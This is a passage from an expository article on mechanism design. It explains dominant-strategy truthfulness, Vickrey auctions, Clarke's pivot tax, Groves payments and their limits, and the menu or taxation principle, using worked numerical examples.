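# Making honest and timely reporting a dominant strategy in mechanism design

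## What does it mean for honest and timely reporting to be a dominant strategy?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that deals with group decisions when the relevant facts are known only to people with a stake in the result. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a town council considering a bridge does not know what it is worth to each resident. Both have to ask, and the people who answer may understate, exaggerate, or wait to answer until it benefits them. The designer tries to write the rules so that nobody gains by misreporting or delaying.

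In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey by the committee for the Nobel prize in economics, Hurwicz added incentives to this framework only in 1972, when he introduced the notion of incentive compatibility. Paul Samuelson had already conjectured in 1954 that no mechanism could provide public goods such as clean air efficiently, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", and economists generally agreed with him until about 1970.

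### Types, reports and payments

Economists call the participants agents. An agent's type is its private information, which for now means how much each possible decision is worth to it. A report is what the agent tells the mechanism about its type. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports a type once, truthfully or not, and the mechanism uses all the reports to compute a decision and each agent's payment.

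Nearly all the results below assume quasi-linear utility, which means that an agent's utility is the value of the decision to it minus the payment it makes. A bidder who values a painting at 80 dollars and gets it for 50 has a utility of 30. A bidder who loses and pays nothing has a utility of 0. The assumption implies that everyone's gains can be measured in money and that a resident doesn't care less about the bridge when she has less money.

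A strategy is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that among rules that don't involve chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. A nontrivial rule without chance can offer this guarantee only if preferences are restricted in some way. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, presents money as one way around this result, since payments give the designer something to adjust besides the decision.

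### A first-price auction with two bidders

Alice and Bob each submit a sealed bid for one item. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and ties go to Alice. The item is worth 80 to Alice. If she bids 80 and wins, she pays 80 and gains nothing. If she knows that Bob has bid 50, she should also bid 50, which wins her the item and gains her 30.

Usually she does not know. Nisan works out her best bid by assuming that each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 (rescaled here to dollars) and that both bidders know this. Suppose Bob bids half his value. His bids are then spread evenly between $0 and $50, so if Alice bids x dollars (up to 50), she wins with probability x/50, and her expected gain is (x/50)(80 − x).

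| Alice's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| 50 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 80 (honest) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best bid is 40, half her value, and the same calculation gives half for any other value. Bob faces the same problem, so if both bid half their values, each is responding optimally to the other.

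In this equilibrium, the bidder who values the item more still wins, because both bidders understate their values in the same proportion. But this depends on what they believe about each other. If Bob's values ran only up to 40 and he still halved them, a bid of 20 would win for certain, and Alice should drop her bid from 40 to 20. If a clerk showed her Bob's sealed bid of 25, she would bid 25 and gain 55, instead of the 40 she would have gained by bidding 40 without seeing his bid. Information about rivals is worth money here, so bidders have a reason to look for it, and one who guesses badly can lose the item to somebody who values it less.

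Alice has a reason to underreport her value because her report determines both whether she wins and what she pays. Nisan points out that removing the price would lead bidders to exaggerate instead. If the auctioneer gives the item away to whoever reports the highest value, every bidder has a reason to report an enormous number. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so Alice's report still determines whether she wins but doesn't set her price.

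### The condition in symbols

Write θᵢ for agent i's true type, rᵢ for any report it might make, and r₋ᵢ for the reports of all the others. Given the reports, the mechanism takes the decision f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) and charges agent i the amount pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ). The value of a decision to an agent of type θᵢ is vᵢ(θᵢ, ·). The mechanism is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if

vᵢ(θᵢ, f(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(θᵢ, f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

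for every agent i, every true type θᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and every set of reports r₋ᵢ from the others. In words: whatever the others report, an agent does at least as well by reporting its true type as by reporting anything else.

The true type θᵢ appears inside the value on both sides because a lie can change the decision and the payment, but not what a decision is worth to the liar. The same honest report also has to be best against every r₋ᵢ, so a single exception breaks the condition. In the first-price auction, Alice's best bid depends on Bob's, and bidding honestly earns her less than that best bid whenever Bob bids below 80.

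The inequality is weak, so an agent may do equally well by lying. It also compares the reports of only one agent at a time, so two bidders who coordinate their lies can still profit in a mechanism that satisfies it.

### What an agent has to believe about the others

Economists also use two weaker conditions, which differ from dominance in how much an agent must take on trust.

Ex post incentive compatibility replaces the others' arbitrary reports r₋ᵢ with their true types θ₋ᵢ. Honesty then has to be best whatever the others' types are, provided the others are honest too. An agent doesn't need to know how likely the others' types are, but it does need confidence that they will report honestly. When each agent's value depends only on its own information, ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility are equivalent in a direct mechanism, because any report a rival could make is the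 honest report of some type. If honesty is best against honest rivals of every type, it is therefore best against every possible report.

Dominance and ex post incentive compatibility differ when values depend on other people's information, as in the auctions used as the running example in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012). Suppose two firms bid for drilling rights, and the rights are worth to each firm its own geological estimate plus half of the other's. The mechanism awards the rights to the firm that reports the higher estimate and charges it one and a half times the loser's report. A firm with an estimate of 50, facing an honest rival with an estimate of 10, wins rights worth 55 and pays 15. Against an honest rival, the winner always gains its own estimate minus the rival's, so a firm wants to win exactly when an honest report would make it win.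 But if the rival reports 48 when its true estimate is 10, the honest firm pays 72 for the same rights, worth 55, and would have done better to report zero. Honesty is therefore ex post incentive compatible in this auction but not dominant.

Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is weaker still. It requires honesty to be best only on average over the types the other agents might have, assuming that they report honestly and that everyone shares correct beliefs about how likely each type is. A mechanism can meet this condition even if an honest agent would have done better by lying in many particular cases, because the agent cannot tell in advance which cases those will be.

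### Why designers prefer the strongest condition

A dominant strategy appeals to an agent because it simplifies the decision. The agent needs to know only its own type and the rules. It gains nothing by forecasting its rivals' behaviour or spying on them, because even if it saw every other report, it could do no better than to report honestly.

Dominant strategies also make the designer's job easier. In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) call such mechanisms "straightforward" and observe that they need less information and computation, and that the planner need not understand the agents' psychology beyond basic self-interest. To construct a mechanism that relies on agents maximising their expected utility, the planner must know the probabilities that agents assign to one another's characteristics, and it is hard to see how the planner would learn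 these. The economist Robert Wilson made a more general criticism in 1987, in a passage that Bergemann and Morris take as their starting point. He argued that game theorists too readily assume that one agent's beliefs about another are common knowledge, and that progress would depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge".

A formal result also supports this preference. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris studied what it takes for a rule to work in the Bayesian sense under every set of beliefs the agents might hold. In a class of environments that includes quasi-linear ones with no restrictions on payments, this requirement is equivalent to ex post implementation, which with private values means implementation in dominant strategies. A designer in such a setting who refuses to rely on beliefs therefore needs dominant strategies. The equivalence fails in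 some cases where the payments must balance.

Requiring a dominant strategy limits what a mechanism can achieve. Dasgupta and colleagues described the appeal of straightforward mechanisms as enormous but "superficial", because in far too many economic environments these mechanisms cannot deliver satisfactory outcomes.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle applies to a decision made once, with all the agents present. If any mechanism, even one with the rounds of bidding, partial messages and negotiation found in real institutions, produces an outcome in dominant strategies, then a truthful direct mechanism produces the same outcome with the same payments. A parallel result holds for Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the dominant-strategy version to Gibbard in 1973 and the Bayesian extension to several researchers working independently,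 including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin.

The proof constructs a new mechanism that simulates the original one. Each agent reports its type, and the new mechanism works out the message that the agent's original strategy prescribes for that type, then applies the original rules to the messages. An agent that lies about its type only changes its message to one it could have sent in the original mechanism and had no reason to prefer.

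When this construction is applied to the auction above, bidders report their values and the mechanism bids half of each value on the bidder's behalf. Alice reports 80 and the mechanism bids 40 for her. If she had reported 60, it would have bid 30, a bid she could have made herself in the original auction and that would have served her less well. Honest reporting is now a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but it is still not a dominant strategy. If Alice knew that Bob had reported 50, she would report 50 too and pay 25 instead of 40. The construction preserves the kind of equilibrium it starts from but cannot strengthen it.

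The principle is most useful for proving impossibility, because if no truthful direct mechanism achieves a goal in dominant strategies, no other mechanism does either. Nisan notes that indirect mechanisms with several rounds of messages can still greatly reduce how much agents have to communicate or compute. The principle also does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have commonly just assumed that agents will tell the truth when doing so is an equilibrium strategy.

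### Reports that have a date

So far every agent has been present from the start. In *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, Friedman and Parkes (2002) consider a café with a limited number of wireless connections and customers who arrive throughout the day. The café doesn't know that a customer wants a connection until she asks for one. If the price looks high when she arrives, she may wait before asking, hoping that other customers will leave and the price will drop.

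An agent's type must also include when she arrives and leaves. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, writes it as θᵢ = (aᵢ, dᵢ, wᵢ), for arrival, departure and value. A customer who comes in at two, leaves at four and would pay 5 dollars for a connection in between has the type (2, 4, 5). Nothing the mechanism does outside that window is worth anything to her. Arrival here means the first period in which the agent is able to report.

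A report now has a time as well as content, and the two are linked, because an agent that claims to arrive at three must send its report at three. Waiting is therefore a kind of misreport. The customer who waits an hour before asking for a connection has in effect reported (3, 4, 5). The inequality needs no change, because the alternatives rᵢ include late reports. When it holds, the dominant strategy is to report one's true type immediately on arrival. Parkes and Singh call this "truthful and immediate revelation" in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*.

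This requirement is harder to meet than in the static case because the reports r₋ᵢ include those of people who have not yet arrived. A customer who reports honestly at two o'clock must have no cause to regret it, whoever arrives at three. She has fewer ways to lie in one respect, since she cannot report before she arrives. But the revelation principle can fail when agents can send messages only while they are present, as Parkes showed.

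The definition also suits what Parkes calls a closed mechanism, in which agents learn nothing about the others' reports before making their own. If later arrivals can see an agent's report and adjust to it, she can no longer treat the others' reports, r₋ᵢ, as fixed when choosing her own. When agents report repeatedly, designers often settle for periodic ex post incentive compatibility, under which honesty is best in each period as long as the others are honest too.

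## How did Vickrey, Clarke and Groves stop a report from setting its author's price?

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known payments that make honest reporting a dominant strategy, in work on auctions, public goods and managers' pay respectively. All three dealt with the static case, where the timing of reports does not matter.

### Vickrey's second-price auction

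Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, began with A. P. Lerner's proposal that, in markets with too few traders to be competitive, a state agency trade at the price competition would have produced. But the agency would have to learn that price from the traders, who could move it in their favour by understating how much they were willing to buy or sell. Vickrey looked for terms of trade that would remove this incentive.

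Vickrey's simplest case is the sale of a single item. In an ordinary ascending auction, the bidding stops when only one bidder remains, which happens at roughly the second-highest value. He wanted a sealed-bid procedure with the same result, and proposed selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Stamp dealers had used such sales in the nineteenth century, according to *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000), but Vickrey explained why bidders should be honest in them.

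Suppose the item is worth 80 to Alice, and let m be the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays m, whatever she bid. As before, she wins ties.

If Alice bids b, an amount below 80, there are three possible outcomes. When m is no higher than b, she wins and pays m, just as she would with an honest bid. When m is above 80, she loses either way. When m is between b and 80, she loses an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her by bidding honestly.

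If she bids some amount b above 80, the result differs from that of an honest bid only when m is above 80 but no higher than b. She then wins and pays more than the item is worth to her.

| Highest rival bid | Alice's gain if she bids 60 | If she bids 80 (honest) | If she bids 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the honest bid does at least as well as the others, so Alice doesn't need to know which row she is in. Vickrey also saw this as a practical advantage, since bidders don't have to appraise the whole market.

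Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, but concluded that this would not be better than charging the second-highest. Suppose Alice values the item at 80 and her rivals bid 90 and 40. If she bids 80 she loses, but if she bids 100 she wins and pays 40. If the rivals had bid 90 and 85, bidding 100 would have made her pay 85 for an item worth 80 to her. Her best bid again depends on theirs, even though her own bid still doesn't affect what she pays when she wins. To make honest bidding her best strategy whatever they bid, the mechanism must both set a price she can't influence and let her win exactly when she would want to buy at that price.

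The idea extends to several identical items when each bidder wants only one. If four identical prints are for sale, the four highest bidders win and each pays the fifth-highest bid.

Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that Vickrey's paper was the first serious attempt by an economist to analyse the details of market rules and design better ones, and that other economists largely ignored it for a decade.

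### Clarke's charge for public goods

An auctioned item goes to a winner who can pay for it, but street lighting benefits everyone on the street, and each resident would like the others to pay. If the town taxes residents in proportion to the benefit they report, they will understate it. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, designed a charge that removes the incentive to understate.

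Suppose each hour of nightly lighting costs 10 dollars, and two residents, Carol and Dan, share the street. The town first assigns each a provisional share of the cost, say 5 dollars an hour. The shares can be any amounts that add up to the full cost and don't depend on anyone's report. Carol and Dan then report how much they value additional lighting. At q hours, Carol values a little more lighting at 12 − q dollars an hour and Dan values it at 8 − q. The town provides lighting up to the point where their combined value for a little more equals its cost, which is 5 hours.

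To calculate Carol's bill, the town works out how much lighting it would have provided if she had reported her assigned share of the cost, 5 dollars an hour, as her value. It would have provided 3 hours, so she pays her share for those, 15 dollars. Clarke calls this the fixed charge, because nothing Carol reports can change it. Her actual report raised the amount to 5 hours. For the extra 2 hours she pays 12 dollars, which is their full cost minus what Dan reports they are worth to him, bringing her bill to 27 dollars.

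If Dan had reported his assigned share, the town would have provided 7 hours, so his fixed charge is 35 dollars. His lower valuation cut the hours to 5, and he receives a rebate of 8 dollars, the cost of the missing hours minus what Carol would have paid for them. He also pays 27 dollars in total.

Each resident's bill can also be split into a 25-dollar share of the cost of the 5 hours provided and an extra 2 dollars. Carol's extra 2 dollars is what Dan loses because her report raised the amount from 3 hours to 5, since he must contribute 5 dollars an hour for added lighting that he values at less. Dan's extra 2 dollars is what Carol loses because his report lowered the amount from 7 hours to 5. This extra payment is the pivot tax, and a resident pays it only if her report changes the decision.

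Carol has no reason to understate her value, because she would give up lighting worth more to her than what she saved. If she overstated it, she would pay more for the extra lighting than it was worth to her.

### Three neighbours and one project

The pivot tax is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no project. Suppose three neighbours have agreed how to divide the cost of a shared wall. Their values for the wall, minus their cost shares, are +40, −25 and −10. The total is +5, so they build it.

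The first neighbour changes the decision. Without her, the others' values add up to −35 and they would not build the wall. By reporting +40 she imposes a loss of 35 on them, so she pays a tax of 35 and keeps a net gain of 5. The second and third neighbours pay no tax because neither changes the decision. The other two values add up to +30 without the second neighbour and +15 without the third, so the wall would be built in either case.

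The second neighbour still loses 25, and may be tempted to exaggerate. If he reports −45, the total falls to −15 and the project stops. But his report has then changed the decision at a cost of 30 to the other two, so he must pay 30 to avoid a loss of 25, which leaves him 5 worse off than if he had reported −25.

| | First (+40) | Second (−25) | Third (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: tax | 35 | 0 | 0 |
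| All honest: final gain | 5 | −25 | −10 |
| Second reports −45: tax | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Second reports −45: final gain | 0 | −30 | 0 |

Here each neighbour must pay to overturn what the others would decide without them. The first can have the wall for 35, and the second can stop it for 30. Each neighbour's report determines whether they pay but cannot change the price.

The 35 goes to someone outside the group, so the tax compensates none of the neighbours, and the second and third are worse off than if the group had never considered the wall. They would stay out if doing so let them avoid the wall's effects. Honest bidders never lose by taking part in an auction where every bidder values every outcome at zero or more, but the pivot tax does not guarantee this when a decision can hurt people.

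### Groves's payment formula

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies a firm whose divisions are run by separate managers. The head of the firm relies on the managers for information when making a decision that affects all the divisions, such as how to divide a scarce resource. A manager who cares only about her own division's profit may exaggerate its need for the resource.

Groves showed that giving every manager a share of the whole firm's profit can work if the head receives the divisions' profits and can distribute them, but each manager then also loses money when a colleague makes a poor decision. He proposed instead that each manager keep her own division's profit and receive a payment equal to what the head expects the other divisions to earn, given all the reports, minus a constant. The constant could be a fee for running the division. The head can calculate the payment without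 knowing whether the reports are accurate.

In symbols, let f(r) be a decision that maximises the total reported value, where r is the full set of reports. Agent i pays

pᵢ(r) = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(rⱼ, f(r)).

The sum is the value of the decision to everyone else, according to their reports. The agent receives this amount and pays hᵢ, which can depend in any way on the others' reports but not on the agent's own. A payment of this form is called a Groves payment.

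To see why it makes honesty dominant, subtract the payment from the agent's true value for the decision. Its utility is

vᵢ(θᵢ, f(r)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(rⱼ, f(r)) − hᵢ(r₋ᵢ).

The agent cannot change the last term. The first two terms add up to the total value of the decision, counting the agent's true value and the others' reported values, so the agent wants the mechanism to choose the decision that maximises this total. The mechanism does that if the agent reports θᵢ, and no other report can lead to a higher total. This holds for every r₋ᵢ, even if the others lie.

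The pivot tax results from setting hᵢ to the greatest total value that the others could achieve if agent i were absent. The agent then pays hᵢ minus the total value the others actually get. In the wall example, the first neighbour pays 0 − (−35) = 35. In a second-price auction, the losing bidders get nothing, but without the winner they could have obtained a value equal to the second-highest bid, so the winner pays that amount. Economists usually call the mechanism with these pivot payments the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG.

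Groves's 1973 theorem shows that honest reporting and good decisions are best for each manager when the other managers also follow the plan, in a model with uncertainty and limited communication. *Incentives and public inputs* (Groves and Loeb, 1975) proved the dominant-strategy result for a setting where agents can communicate their values in full. According to *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979), Clarke had already done so for the case in which a single number describes each person's preferences.

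### Can any other payments do the same job?

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, largely ruled out finding an entirely different formula that would also make people honest while keeping the 35 among the neighbours. They proved that if agents might have any preferences over the possible decisions, and the mechanism always chooses an efficient decision, only Groves payments make honesty dominant. The result also holds if the agents might have any continuous preferences.

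An auction with one rival shows why. Suppose Bob bids 50 and Alice's value could be anything from 0 to 100. Efficiency requires her to win whenever her value is above 50. If winning cost her 60 more than losing, she would prefer to lose with a value of 55, and would report a value below 50. If winning cost her only 40 more, she would report a value above 50 to win even if her value were 45. She is honest at every value only if winning costs her exactly 50 more than losing. The designer can still charge her a fee or pay her a subsidy, as long as she can't influence it.

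But suppose everyone knows that Alice's value is either 20 or 80. Then any price difference between 20 and 80 makes her honest, so Groves payments are no longer the only solution. Uniqueness therefore requires a rich enough set of possible values, and Laffont and Green's condition was very demanding. Designers often know something about people's preferences, for example that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and might have hoped to use this knowledge.

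Holmström showed that it rarely helps. He proved uniqueness whenever the set of possible valuation functions is "smoothly connected", meaning that any function in the set can change gradually into any other without leaving the set, at a rate that stays bounded over the relevant decisions. Every convex set qualifies, since the average of any two functions in a convex set is also in the set. Holmström's examples include the set of all concave functions, and even the set of all concave quadratic ones.

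Holmström's proof writes any candidate payment as a Groves payment in which hᵢ may depend on the agent's own report. An honest report already maximises total value, so at a smooth maximum a small lie reduces that total by an even smaller amount. If hᵢ changed at a steady rate as the report changed, the agent could gain more through hᵢ from a small lie than it would lose from the lower total. For honesty to be optimal, the rate of change must therefore be zero almost everywhere along the path from one valuation to another. Holmström also ruled out sudden jumps, so hᵢ must be constant.

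Holmström constructed an example in which a sharp kink in an agent's value breaks the uniqueness argument. The agent's value falls abruptly on either side of its preferred decision, so even a small lie loses it a noticeable amount. The designer can then add a small payment that rises with the agent's report without making exaggeration worthwhile. Holmström still concluded that "for all practical purposes" a designer who wants dominance has to accept Groves payments and their drawbacks. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, extends the uniqueness result to agents whose values change over time.

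### Money leaves the group, or has to come in

The neighbours could try to keep the 35 by dividing it between the second and the third, who would get 17.50 each. But if the second neighbour then reported −29 instead of −25, the group would still build the wall, the first neighbour's tax would rise to 39, and the second neighbour's half would rise to 19.50. He would have a reason to lie because his report affects the size of his refund.

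A more elaborate refund can't balance the budget in general. For example, two neighbours might each value a project at +10 or −10, net of costs. With Groves payments, their combined payment is h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁) minus the total value of the decision. The budget therefore balances only if h₁(r₂) + h₂(r₁) equals that total value, which is 20 if both report +10 and 0 otherwise. Adding this requirement over the two cases in which the neighbours agree gives four h terms that must sum to 20. The same four terms must sum to 0 over the two cases in which they disagree, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ balances the budget in every case. Where the set of possible values is rich enough for the uniqueness theorem to apply, no mechanism can therefore guarantee dominance, efficiency and a balanced budget together.

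In a market, pivot payments can instead produce a deficit. Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 60. The buyer pays the seller's cost of 20 and the seller receives the buyer's value of 60, so someone else has to contribute the missing 40. Vickrey's proposed state marketing agency would likewise pay sellers more in total than it collected from buyers. He doubted that such a scheme could ever justify its demands on public funds. Every modification he found that reduced the cost either required outside information about the right price or again gave traders a reason to lie.

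Clarke replied that the surplus is usually tiny for public goods. He estimated it as a fraction D²/(2(n − 1)) of the good's cost, where n is the number of people and D is the relative gap between a person's assigned share and the price implied by the others' reports. With eleven people and a gap of 10%, the surplus is 0.05% of the cost. The estimate assumes that the gap is the same for everyone and that demand responds to price in a particular way. It also concerns goods whose quantity the group can adjust, such as hours of lighting. A close decision about a single wall, like the neighbours' decision, can still generate a tax much larger than the net benefit.

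Clarke also suggested that the government estimate the surplus in advance and return that amount to everyone before they report. This refund doesn't depend on anyone's report, so it doesn't change their incentives. The budget then balances on average if the estimate is right, but not in every case.

When thousands of people report, each person is unlikely to have much effect on the decision, so she has little reason to work out what street lighting, for example, is worth to her. Clarke accepted this but pointed out that every method of collective choice has the same problem. He expected most people to let the government estimate their demand from facts such as income, and those with unusual tastes to form groups that would report for them.

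Another response is to give up dominance. Holmström noted that Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility could resolve some of the negative conclusions. The designer pays each agent the expected value its report creates for the others, calculated from shared beliefs about their types instead of their actual reports. If types are independent, this amount depends only on the agent's own report, so the others can fund it without changing their own incentives. *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, adds incomplete information to Groves and Loeb's public-input model. The budget can now balance exactly, but the designer needs to know the agents' beliefs, the requirement that dominant strategies were meant to remove.

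### Revenue can be low

When bidders are alike, a second-price auction raises as much on average as a first-price auction, because bidders in a first-price auction bid less than the item is worth to them. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, both auctions bring in about 33 on average.

The two auctions can bring in different amounts when bidders are not alike. Vickrey analysed a case in which everyone knows one bidder's value exactly, while the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, scaled here to run from 0 to 100. The first-price auction brings in more if the known value is above about 43. At a known value of 80, the second-price auction brings in only 48 on average. Vickrey thought that such large and obvious differences between bidders would be rare in an active market. He also expected the second-price auction to attract more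 bidders because it is simpler, which would raise the price.

A seller can also set a reserve price, a minimum below which the item stays unsold. The reserve acts like one more bid that the bidders can't influence, so honest bidding remains a dominant strategy. In the example with two similar bidders, a reserve of 50 raises average revenue from about 33 to about 42. But it also makes the auction less efficient, because a quarter of the time both bids are below 50 and the item goes unsold.

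Revenue can fall much further when some buyers want a package. Suppose a government sells an eastern and a western radio licence. One firm will pay 100 for the pair but nothing for either alone, and a second firm values the eastern licence at 90. The first firm wins both and pays 90. If a third firm joins and values the western licence at 90, the second and third firms win one licence each. Under pivot payments, each pays 10, because the other firms would get a value of 100 from the licences if it were absent and get only 90 when it takes part. The additional bidder cuts the government's revenue from 90 to 20, even though the first firm was willing to pay 100. A reserve price would help here too, provided the government knew roughly where to set it.

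### Groups can collude

Agents who coordinate their lies can avoid the pivot tax. In the wall example, the second and third neighbours could agree to report −50 each. The project would then stop, and removing either one's report wouldn't change that, because the other's −50 would still outweigh the first neighbour's +40. Neither would pay any tax, and together they would avoid losses of 35.

In a second-price auction, collusion can be simpler still. If Alice values the item at 80 and Bob at 50, Bob can agree to bid nothing. If there are no other bidders, Alice then pays nothing instead of 50 and can share the saving with Bob. Bob has no reason to break the agreement, since Alice still bids 80 and he could only win by paying 80 for an item he values at 50. A ring of bidders gains only if it includes the two highest bidders, because otherwise an outsider's bid still sets the price or wins the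 item. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls such behaviour "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue" in auctions generally.

In a package auction, bidders who would lose if they were honest can profit by misreporting together. In the two-licence example, if the second and third firms valued their licences at only 40 each and reported honestly, the first firm would win both. If each reported 100 instead, they would win, and each would pay nothing, because the other firms' highest total reported value would be 100 whether or not that firm took part. A single company that wanted both licences could do the same by entering under two names.

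The seller can also cheat, by inserting a false bid of 79 after seeing Alice's bid of 80. Vickrey proposed that bidders send their bids to a trusted third party, who would certify them and deliver them to the seller all at once. The winner would also see the second-highest bid. He admitted that an agent running the sale could still show the winning bid to the second-highest bidder and offer a bribe to withdraw, so that the winner paid only the third-highest bid.

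Clarke argued that, for public goods, people in all but the smallest groups would gain too little from collusion to justify the trouble of organising. He was thinking of side deals to reduce the small surplus in his scheme, and his argument is less convincing for neighbours who can stop a project or bidders who can split the entire price of a painting. In those cases the designer has to rely on secrecy, competition from outsiders and the law.

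### The best decision may be too hard to find

To allocate one item efficiently, an auctioneer only has to find the highest bid. An auction of 20 different licences has more than a million possible packages, and a bidder could place a different value on each. Even if bidders could report all these values, finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

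The proof that honesty is dominant relied on the mechanism choosing the decision with the highest total value, so it doesn't apply if the mechanism uses an approximate method as a shortcut and keeps the same payment formula. Suppose an auctioneer accepts the largest bids first and skips any that conflict with bids already accepted. One firm values a pair of licences at 100, a second values the eastern licence alone at 80, and a third values the western licence alone at 80. If everyone bids honestly, the first firm wins the pair, although giving the licences to the other two would have produced a total value of 160.

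Now the eastern bidder reports 110. The auctioneer accepts that bid first, skips the bid for the pair, and gives the western licence to the remaining firm. If the auctioneer calculates pivot payments with the same shortcut, the eastern bidder pays 100 − 80 = 20 for a licence worth 80 to her. Her lie earns her 60 and also corrects the auctioneer's mistake, since the resulting allocation is efficient.

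One remedy is to limit the decisions that the mechanism considers and find the best of those exactly. For example, the auctioneer might announce in advance that the licences will be sold only as a pair. The proof still applies, because the mechanism maximises total reported value over a list that no bidder can influence. But in the example, the pair would go to the first firm, giving a total value of 100 rather than 160. A designer who instead wants to use a shortcut like the auctioneer's needs a different payment formula, and for some shortcuts, no formula makes honesty dominant.

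## What do all truthful mechanisms have in common?

Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy when the mechanism picks the decision with the highest total value. A seller who wants revenue, or an auctioneer who relies on a shortcut, uses a different decision rule and needs to know whether any payments can make it truthful. One principle determines whether such payments exist for every rule of this kind.

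### Every truthful mechanism offers a menu

Fix the reports of everyone except Alice. As she varies her own report, she can obtain different outcomes at different prices. Her menu is the list of all the outcomes she could obtain in this way, with their prices. A mechanism is truthful if and only if, for every agent and every set of reports from the others, it meets two conditions:

- Each outcome on the agent's menu has a single price, whichever report the agent uses to obtain it. This is own-report independence.
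- An honest report gives the agent its favourite item on the menu, meaning the one with the greatest value minus price.

*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea back at least to Peter Hammond in 1979. Economists call it the taxation principle, following work by Roger Guesnerie in 1981. An income tax schedule is such a menu, since it sets a tax for each income and lets people choose how much to earn.

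If both conditions hold, the agent can't change its menu, and an honest report gets it the best item on that menu, so no lie can help. Parkes (2005), in *Computational Mechanism Design and Auctions*, also proves the converse, that honesty is dominant only if both conditions hold. Suppose two reports lead to the same outcome, but one costs 50 and the other 45. An agent whose honest report costs 50 would then make the other report. Or suppose an honest report gets an agent one outcome when it would prefer another item on its menu. Every item on the menu can be obtained by some report, so the agent would make the report that obtains the item it prefers.

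This second half of the proof assumes that the agent can make the more profitable report. If some lies are impossible, for example because agents cannot report before they arrive, a truthful mechanism may let an agent's own report affect its price.

In a second-price auction where Bob bids 50, Alice's menu is the painting for 50 or nothing for 0. A first-price auction breaks the first condition because the price Alice pays for the painting is her own bid. An auction that charges the third-highest bid meets the first condition but breaks the second, because Alice can bid honestly and lose the painting even when her menu offers it for less than it is worth to her.

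Groves payments also define a menu. In the earlier sale of two radio licences, one firm bid 100 for the pair and two others bid 90 for one licence each. On the menu for the firm that wants the eastern licence, that licence costs 10, which is the firm's pivot payment. The western licence costs 100, because the others could get a value of 100 from both licences but nothing from the eastern one alone. The pair also costs 100. The firm takes the eastern licence and gains 80.

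Designing the agents' menus is difficult because a single outcome must be every agent's favourite at once, as Dobzinski (2016) points out in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*. If an auctioneer offered one painting to both Alice and Bob for 30, both would want it. A second-price auction avoids this by offering each of them the painting at the other's bid, so at most one of them strictly wants to buy.

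Menus also affect how much agents have to communicate. Dobzinski proved that in auctions where bidders can have any valuations, they must exchange at least enough bits to specify which of the possible menus a bidder faces.

### Menus without money

The principle also covers mechanisms without payments, such as those that assign students to schools. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) state in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* that such a mechanism is truthful if and only if each student always gets her favourite school from her menu. If students choose one at a time in a fixed order, a student's menu is the set of schools that still have places when her turn comes.

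The menu is harder to see in deferred acceptance, a widely used procedure. Suppose each school has one place. Each student applies to her favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, which may displace students a school had kept, until no rejected student has a school left to apply to. It isn't obvious that a student should rank schools honestly, since she might seem to risk losing a place elsewhere by listing an ambitious choice first.

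Gonczarowski and colleagues found a direct way to compute her menu. They leave the student out and run the procedure on everyone else, with the schools making the offers. Her menu consists of every school that gives her a higher priority than the student it is matched with. The original procedure assigns her to the school she ranks highest on this menu. Her report doesn't affect the menu, so she can't get a better school by misreporting her ranking. Experimenters have since tested whether people understand the mechanism better when it is described this way.

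### One item: monotone rules and critical values

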